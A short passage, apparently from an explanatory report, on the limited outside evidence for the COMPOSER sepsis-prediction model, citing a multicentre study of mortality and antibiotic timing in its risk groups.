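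Evidence from other hospitals is still limited. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a multicentre study, used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis and examined mortality and antibiotic timing in these groups. It did not test whether the alert or the abstention improved care.
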